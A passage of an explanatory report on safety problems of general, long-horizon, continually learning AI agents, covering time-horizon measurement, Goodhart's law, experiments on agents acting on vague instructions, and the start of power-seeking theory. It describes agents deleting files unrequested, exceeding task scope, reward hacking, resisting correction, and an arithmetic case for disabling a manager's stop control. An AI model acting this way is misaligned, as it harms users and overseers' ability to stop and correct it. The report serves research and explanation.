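# Why AI agents that are more general, work longer and learn in use raise new safety, robustness and beneficence problems

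## What it means for an agent to be more general, work longer and keep learning

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Most agents in use in 2026 are built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on a great deal of text. The model produces an action as text, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next action. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. A chatbot that answers a question about train times is hardly an agent, but the same model becomes one when its developer lets it look up the timetable, pick a train and pay for the ticket.

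AI agents are taking on more kinds of tasks, working for longer without a reset, and increasingly changing their behavior in response to what they encounter after release. Researchers have argued for about a decade that such changes make AI systems harder to keep safe, robust and beneficial.

### Three changes that can come apart

A general-purpose agent is one that a developer releases for many kinds of task, most of them not listed in advance. A long-horizon task takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so early choices affect what happens much later. Learning during deployment, also called online or continual learning, is any lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by what it encounters after release.

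An agent can have any one of these three traits without the others. A chess program with fixed settings only plays chess and doesn't learn from its games, but a careless move on turn ten can lose it the game on turn fifty. A plain chatbot can discuss tax law, poetry and plumbing, but each exchange is short and the chatbot retains nothing from it. The recommender that picks the next video on a streaming site does one small job in a fraction of a second, but it keeps adjusting to what people watch.

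The newest products combine all three properties. A coding agent may accept almost any request, work on it overnight and keep notes for next time. When such an agent fails, it is hard to tell which property caused the failure, and this difficulty affects much of the evidence about agents in use.

Working "longer" can mean running for more hours, taking more steps, or doing work that would take a person more time. These measures can differ, since an agent may finish in twenty minutes what takes an engineer a day.

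### Safety, robustness and beneficence

Safety here means not causing serious harm, even by accident. If an agent is asked to free up space on a laptop and deletes the only copy of the family photographs, it has failed on safety even though it completed the task.

Robustness means behaving as intended even when conditions differ from those in training and testing. An agent that has booked appointments correctly in London for months may read 04/07 on a Boston clinic's form as 4 July, when the clinic means 7 April. Researchers call this kind of change in conditions a distribution shift.

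Beneficence means serving the real interests of users and others affected, not only the goal that someone measures. For example, a customer-service agent whose operator counts closed complaints can close many of them by wearing customers down until they give up. Scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture is called reward hacking. The agent might wear customers down just as reliably in every country where the company trades, which would make it robust but not beneficent.

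### Where an agent keeps what it learns

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. They normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Everything else that shapes a response has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. An agent's window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the actions so far and their results.

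A long task fills the model's context window. The surrounding software can then drop the oldest text, or have the model write a summary and continue from it, which developers call compaction. It can also have the agent save notes to a file and reread them later. Each method can lose information. For example, a user might say at the start that the agent must leave the billing folder alone. If the model writes a summary six hours later that covers the state of the code but omits this instruction, the agent continues without it, and the user may see no sign that it is gone.

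Information an agent gains within a context window is lost when the session ends unless the software saves it. If a user corrects the spelling of a name, the agent may spell it correctly for the rest of the conversation, but this counts as learning during deployment only if the correction is stored somewhere that outlasts the session. There are four main places to store it.

| Place | What changes | Example |
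|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network itself, through further training | A developer retrains a model on the suggestions that users accepted |
| Persistent memory | Text or data that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones | A note that the user has a nut allergy |
| Skills | Written instructions for one kind of task, which the agent loads when that task comes up | A page on how a company lays out its invoices |
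| Tools | Programs that the agent can run | A script that the agent wrote to fetch bank statements and now reuses |

Where an agent stores what it learns affects how easily people can check or undo the learning. A person can read a memory file and delete a line, but nobody can do the same with weights, where the effect of one experience may be spread across billions of numbers. A note in a memory file also has no effect until the software loads it, whereas a change to the weights can affect every task the model does.

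### Where the concern comes from

The concern is older than agents built on language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is faster, or disable its vision so that it finds no messes. Cleaning strategies it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

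Amodei and colleagues then named three trends that made such problems more pressing. The first was the promise of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, so that the system and its surroundings keep affecting each other. The second was the move to more complex agents and environments, where there is more to damage and there are more ways to game a reward. The third was increasing autonomy. A system that only gives recommendations can do only limited harm, while one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people may not be able to correct. They wrote that accidents can happen without any of these trends, and described each trend as a "possible amplifier".

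That list overlaps only partly with generality, length and learning. A closer match is a sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a map of research topics that Richard Mallah wrote for a 2017 conference. Mallah wrote that as agents perform a wider variety of tasks, learn more online and become more general-purpose, challenges in "safety, robustness, and beneficence increase substantially". The sentence does not mention agents working longer, and Mallah supported it with a single reference before moving on to his catalogue of topics.

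*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, includes persistence, which is whether a system operates for long periods without a reset. A persistent system can detect slow patterns that a system run briefly would miss. It also has more time to drift from its design, encounter distribution shifts, suffer component failures, and carry out long-term strategies that its operator has overlooked.

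Their entry on adaptation through feedback describes how a system that updates on the results of its actions can pick up feedback that nobody meant to give. Suppose some behaviour happens to gain the system extra computing power, which improves its score. The update strengthens that behaviour, and the system has in effect learned to acquire resources. Cutting off the intended feedback does not entirely remove the problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave the example of a diagnosis assistant whose designers cut it off from feedback after release. The assistant still gets some feedback from which questions doctors ask it, how often, and in what form.

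These arguments rest on plausible mechanisms and predate the wide use of general-purpose agents built on language models. They give reasons to look for certain failures, but how often those failures occur, and whether they grow as agents change, has to be measured.

### How far generality and length have gone

Of the three, generality has advanced furthest, at least in the range of tasks agents accept. A user in 2026 can give the same agent a spreadsheet, a bug report or a holiday to plan, though it may not do them all well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's own capability index.

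The time horizon is a widely used measure of how long a task an AI model can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates it for each leading model as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure as it stood before METR's latest update.

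METR assembled 228 tasks, broadly to do with software, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. A short one might be to look up a fact, a longer one to train a classifier. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks that gave no usable figure, and an expert's value stood in. Each model then attempted the tasks, usually several times over, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

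log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. When *p* is 80%, the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. With a β of 0.7, chosen only for illustration, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one. The horizon for reliable work is therefore likely to be much shorter than the 50% horizon.

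METR's time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs, since it ignores the time the model takes. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from which task the model gets, and running it again on a task it has failed will often produce another failure.

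METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), left that long-run figure almost unchanged but found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

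Those figures are consistent with the earlier ones. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, or a little over five hours. Ten months of doubling at the November rate would bring that to about 37 hours. Growth has been faster than at least one informed forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalled that her median guess in January for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40.

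### How far to trust the long end of the scale

METR's own staff have warned that the longest horizons are the least certain. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. By the time its successor, Opus 4.6, was tested, the suite had almost no tasks hard enough to distinguish between strong models. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but does not take the specific number literally.

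The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found models weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The times humans need for the new long tasks are again estimates. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

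METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In their October 2026 critique, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with a flexible curve and found that this roughly holds over most of the range but fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

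The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and the paper does not dispute the exponential growth. Its more worrying point for 2026 is that the tasks it analysed reach only about 30 hours, and longer tasks need not follow the same curve. The curve could flatten again or steepen, and a week-long horizon is just beyond the range of the data.

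*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a different weakness, which is that METR treats the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The check did not test for the possible bias of METR giving harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could also change the doubling time.

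Results on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried its method on video understanding, the time a task took humans poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam made the extrapolations by converting scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap comes from the conversion rather than METR's measurements. Even so, a well-defined task with an automatic scorer is probably much easier than office work that takes a person the same number of hours. The rise in task length is well supported, but the claim that an agent can do "a week's work" holds only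 for well-defined, automatically scored tasks.

### Which kinds of learning are in products

Learning after release has no comparable measure, and how common it is depends on where the learning is stored. Persistent memory is already ordinary. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to draw on a user's past conversations. Coding agents commonly read a file of project notes at the start of a session, and many can add to it. Anthropic introduced skills for Claude in October 2025, as folders of instructions and scripts that the model loads when a task needs them. People write many of these skills, but an agent with access to the folder can write them too. Agents can also make their own tools. A coding agent that saves a useful script and runs it again the next week has changed its own later behaviour.

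Some AI systems also update their weights based on use. Recommenders and advertising systems have retrained on people's clicks for many years. In 2025, the company Cursor described how it retrains its editor's code-suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions, and releases new versions within the day. That model has a narrow job, but developers of general-purpose models more often collect data from use, train a new version and test it before release, so the weights mostly stay fixed between versions.

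General-purpose agents whose weights change continuously with experience are still mainly a research project. One long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material tends to damage what it could do before. So the agents that people describe in 2026 as learning on the job are mostly fixed networks with growing collections of files. Such an agent can still change a great deal as its files change, because it takes its instructions from them.

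### What different kinds of evidence can show

The case that these changes cause new problems rests on several kinds of evidence. The first is theoretical argument, which can show that a failure follows from stated assumptions, and sometimes that it gets worse as tasks become more numerous or longer, but not how often it occurs.

A controlled experiment is the best way to find a cause, because it can vary one property, such as the length of a task, and hold the rest fixed. But the setting is artificial, and the experiment often uses a model that developers have since replaced. Observing agents in everyday use gives a better idea of how often something happens under ordinary conditions, but the effects of the three changes are hard to separate, and the companies that run the agents hold most of the data. Incident reports can prove that a failure is possible outside a laboratory, sometimes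 in useful detail. They cannot show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, and many failures never become public.

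## Why a wider range of tasks is harder to specify and test

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) makes a well-known argument about generality that starts with the design of a toaster. The designer imagines bread and what the heating element will do to it, and builds the toaster accordingly. The toaster itself has no representation of its purpose, so a cloth put in the slot may catch fire. Engineers design nuclear reactors in much the same way, but with far more care. They list the events that could happen inside the reactor, such as a valve failing, and make sure none of them becomes a catastrophe.

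This method already fails for Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not approve its moves one by one, because there are too many possible positions. A program limited to moves they recognised as good would also have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting individual moves and relied instead on the moves tending to lead to positions that are wins under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it depends on a move's distant results.

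A general system has no set of rules that defines success, and it will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users have imagined, so nobody can list the good actions in advance. The designer has to ask for something like "actions whose consequences do not harm people", which a system can satisfy only by working out the consequences of what it does. Nobody can check its behaviour in every setting, so checking its safety means checking "what the system is trying to do". Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer to an engineer who vouches for an aeroplane's safety without knowing how it will fly.

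Deep Blue could only play chess, but its moves were unpredictable because it chose them by search. Success in chess has an exact definition, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A more general system has no such definition of success, and its failures can do harm outside a game. Checking it case by case therefore cannot be complete, though it may be useful. Developers still have no dependable way to read a large network's aims from its weights, so in practice they test its behaviour.

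### How fast the cases multiply

Suppose an agent picks one of 3 actions at each step and a task takes five steps. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and a tester could check them all. If the agent picks from 20 tools instead, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, and if the task also takes ten steps, there are about 10 trillion. Even these counts are too low, because they treat every email the agent might send as the same action.

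Testing each tool separately can miss harms that arise when an agent uses several together. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that operations which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, reading a salary file and posting to the company's message board may each be fine, but an agent should not read the file and then immediately post to the board.

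Testing can still work when the number of possible sequences is huge, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on how many possibilities it is drawn from. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, 300 randomly chosen runs will include at least one failure about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* random runs without a failure allow 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so 3,000 such runs allow the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand. That is probably good enough if the failures are minor, such as booking an aisle seat instead of a window seat.

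A test of 3,000 runs has only a 0.3% chance of catching a failure that happens once in a million runs and wipes a company's records. An agent that performs ten million runs a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas released models process billions a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if an agent has a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times.

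Testers can estimate the risk of a failure before they see one. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny and the behaviour never appears. They converted *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending that line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

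The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption is weakest for a general-purpose agent, because its developer has not listed the tasks and users keep inventing new ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that a model's risk scores on everyday inputs may reveal little about its scores on unusual ones. If so, nobody can forecast the rare failures from the everyday inputs alone. The main difficulty with a broad agent is therefore knowing what to sample from, more than the trillions of sequences.

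### What an instruction leaves out

An instruction specifies a result but leaves nearly everything else unstated. The designer of a robot lawnmower can address the unstated requirements once, by adding a boundary wire and a blade guard. But someone who tells a general agent to "tidy up the project" has not mentioned the backups, a colleague's half-finished work or the folder that the accountant needs in April. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an instruction as an "imperfect proxy" for what the user intends, which is why a harmless request can cause harm even without an attacker.

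In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when instructions leave gaps. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. The environment, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, but the versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. Five combinations of agent software and model ran without asking for permission, and a script compared the system before and after each run. The table shows how often the agent did the right thing and nothing more, as a share of the runs in which it acted.

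| What Ji and colleagues varied | Clearest or mildest version | Vaguest or most dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Damage a mistake could do | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When the instruction mentioned only "the old one" and several things were old, the agents mostly picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They acted about as often on shared or live systems, where a mistake could do more damage, as on contained ones (64.0% and 65.5% of runs).

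These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4, are weaker than the best of late 2026. The experiment also varied how vague the instructions were, not how general the agents were. It supports one step in the argument, that agents often guess when an instruction leaves something out. Broader agents plausibly receive more instructions of this kind, but Ji and colleagues did not test that.

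A test that checks only whether the task got done will miss many changes that nobody requested. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes. One open-source agent, smolagents running GPT-5, altered the written description of the function it was completing in 50.5% of coding tasks, and deleted files without a request in 24% of file-management tasks. Editing a description is usually minor, but deleting a file may not be. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered the description in only 2.2% of the coding tasks. Both products accept a wide range of coding work, so the range of tasks an agent accepts does not by itself determine how often it makes unrequested changes.

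### Goodhart's law and the case for a limit

Training improves a numerical score that never quite matches what the developer wants. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In a well-known example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. That agent played only one game, so the law applies to narrow systems too, and whether a wider range of tasks makes the problem worse is an open question.

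Mathematicians have worked out when it becomes serious. Call the true goal *G*, the measured score *M* and the error between them *ξ*, so that *M* = *G* + *ξ*. Optimising hard means keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds some threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to cases where the error depends on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, then for large *m* the average goal among the survivors is approximately

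E[ G | M > m ] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so each extra ten points of score bring about eight points of what the developer wanted. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the very top candidates the score stops telling better from worse, yet the goal keeps rising.

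When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from enormous errors. The goal can then stall below its maximum, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law, or fall to its minimum, which is the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They write that training never meets its objective exactly, because the network is finite, the data are only a sample and the training algorithm finds an approximate solution. The objective also omits part of what the developer intends. In a general-purpose system, the resulting gap can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves unconstrained, which makes the strong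 form a "plausible default". They add that an agent in this state would tend to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, they recommend stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

The claims about imperfect training and imperfect objectives are sound, but they show only that a gap exists, and a gap can be harmless. The conclusion depends on the claim about tails, which is also where generality enters the argument, and that claim is weakly supported. Having many unconstrained directions does not produce a heavy tail, because the sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors is also light-tailed. Maier and colleagues also hold that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. That condition is too strict when the goal and the error are independent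 and both follow bell curves. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the fraction above is still 0.2, so the goal keeps rising, though slowly.

The few available measurements lean mildly against the claim. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two open reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Both models were small, a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards could behave worse. They also note that an upper bound on the reward prevents the catastrophic case. This is a different remedy from limiting optimisation.

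The argument that agents will resist correction assumes that they acquire such incentives, which critics dispute. A limit is also hard to set in practice, because a developer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether a proposed limit is safely below it. The paper gives good reason to check a general system against something other than its training score, but it does not show that a limit is necessary.

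### More people and no common measure

Breadth also makes it harder to say what a good result is. Unlike a chess program, which affects its opponent, an agent with access to email, money and servers affects people who never chose to use it. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14 to 38% of runs when the job concerned a single bounded object, such as a file or a branch. When the job went through shared controls, they did so in 60% of runs for deployment and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure. A change to a shared setting affects everyone who depends on it, even if the user asked about one service.

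Those people's interests can conflict with the user's. An agent that schedules a meeting at the best time for a manager in London may take up a colleague's evening in Singapore. The designer of a hospital triage tool can settle such conflicts once, in a rule that others can inspect and dispute, but the designer of a general agent does not know which conflicts will come up. Maier and colleagues point out that people and cultures disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough to write down as a single function.

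There is also no obvious unit for comparing a correct translation, a working program and a pleasant holiday. User approval is available for all three, but it leaves out effects the user has not yet seen. A user who clicks "thumbs up" at the end of a session has probably not heard from the colleague in Singapore, and cannot yet know whether the program will fail next month.

### Broad ability from bounded services

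Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether broad ability has to come from a general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new ones. In his example, a superb translation system might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still to turn one text into another, and it ends when the translation is done. Developers can test a stable product with a specific purpose extensively before release, which gives them back much of the advantage that the designer of a simple product such as a toaster has.

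*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) adds the security argument that engineers can give a module with a well-defined job only the access that job needs, which limits the damage from a flaw or a break-in. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that a claim about the safety of software means nothing without a context of use. That seems too strong. Dobbe gives the example of aviation, which uses an imperfect weather model safely because pilots are trained for surprises. This suggests that a general model could also be part of a safe system.

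Drexler's proposal leaves open what happens when the services combine. A request to organise an elderly parent's move needs something to choose the services, pass information between them and notice what is missing, and this coordinator faces the same problem of unforeseen cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence could arise from the interaction of narrower agents, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that narrow systems could collude. Drexler concedes that his model brings "ample risks" and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such a collection need more study. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of specialisation, based on a statistical result called Stein's paradox: learning from several sets of data together can beat learning from each one separately.

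### Whether general models understand what people leave unsaid

Another reply is that breadth makes systems safer in one respect. Training on a great deal of human writing very likely teaches a model that family photographs matter, which a simple script for clearing disk space has no way to learn. Drexler suggested training models on news, fiction, law and advice columns to predict human approval, then using those predictions as common-sense constraints on other systems. Breadth also helps meet Bostrom and Yudkowsky's requirement that a safe general system foresee the consequences of its actions, since it can hardly do so without broad knowledge.

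Ji and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since agents handled vague wording about the action better than a missing target. But the agents acted almost as often when the instructions indicated that a mistake would affect a live system. An agent may be able to predict what its user would want, but its training may not have made it act on that prediction. Training can produce this gap through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, or through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow, flawed task leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

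## How longer tasks change an agent's errors and incentives

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and one failed step ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish the 500-step task even half the time, it would have to fail no more than about one step in 720.

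The chance of harm also grows with the number of steps. If one step in 10,000 does some damage, a run of 1,000 steps has nearly a 10% chance of including such a step. Ten separate runs of 100 steps carry the same total risk, but someone can check the results between short runs and cancel the remaining runs, whereas a long run may continue for hundreds of steps after the damage.

### The half-life model

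In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's data on task length. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success then decays as a radioactive material does, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. With a horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

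S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is *h* · ln *p* / ln 0.5. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore manage tasks of about 5 hours at 80% reliability, but only 14 minutes at 99%. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the length by ten.

Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work also has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work in a row.

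Agents can repair some of their mistakes, which the analysis so far ignores. A coding agent whose program crashes, for example, can read the error message and try again. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then cause the task to fail, and the chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. That chance still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly, so it is back down to 37% at 1,000 steps. The decline stops being exponential only if the agent gets better or worse at avoiding and repairing errors as the task goes on.

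People may be better than agents at fixing their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that better recovery from mistakes might explain this, but pointed out that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern. Agents have also improved. METR's staff read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating an action that had already failed.

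The same METR paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the half-life model predicts about three times. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another analyst fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a parameter *k* for how the failure rate changes over a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

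The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters a lot away from the 50% mark, as the formula shows for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
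| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The 99% row mostly illustrates the risk of extrapolation. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this success rate, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

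### Why the curve does not show what happens inside a task

An agent's failure rate can fall over time because runs on harder tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easier tasks. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that an agent that has survived the first hour has understood the task and will probably finish. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5% per hour. After 30 hours, most runs on the harder tasks have failed and the average risk is down to 1.5%, even though the risk for each kind of task hasn't changed.

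Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve is no steeper than a certain slope, tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce it exactly, and so can tasks in which the failure rate rises. In those cases, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the failure rate rises during a task.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, an assumption behind *p*ⁿ. The models received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to compute a chain of values, each from the one before. The 24-step version of every problem was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, another open model, success on the first 48 steps fell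 by about 31 percentage points when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

So *p* fell as *n* grew, and an estimate of *p* from the short task would have been too high for the long one. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop, though they added only 144 tokens (word fragments). On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in agents' ordinary work. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task. Splitting a long job into parts and checking each result before starting the next part may therefore help, provided that people can check those results.

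### When a longer horizon changes what pays

A longer horizon can also change which actions serve an agent's goal, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

An agent might get 1 unit of reward for each step of a task, with a 1% chance after each step that something ends the task early. It can remove this risk by first spending two steps on an action that earns no reward. If it starts work immediately, its expected reward over *n* steps is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 100 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ). If it removes the risk first, it gets *n* − 2, ignoring the risk during those two steps.

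| Steps available | Start work at once | Remove the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 100 | 63 | 98 |

The action becomes worthwhile for the agent at 22 steps, or at 24 if the calculation includes the risk during the first two steps. The agent has the same goal in both rows, and only the horizon differs.

The two-step action could be saving the work to a second disk in case the first one fails, as any careful person would, or disabling the control that lets a manager stop the run. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an agent that counts only units of work has equal reason to do either.

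Theorists usually describe the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a reward that arrives *k* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, so an agent with a γ close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight. If the task has no fixed end and γ is 0.9, starting at once is worth 9.2 units and removing the risk first is worth 8.1. If γ is 0.99, starting at once is worth 50 units and removing the risk first is worth 98.

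### The theorem on power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how many goals create such incentives, since one example with a convenient goal does not show that they are common. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It always follows an optimal policy, meaning the choice of actions that brings the most reward. To count goals, they took any assignment of rewards to states, shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way, and asked in how many of the shuffles a given action is optimal.

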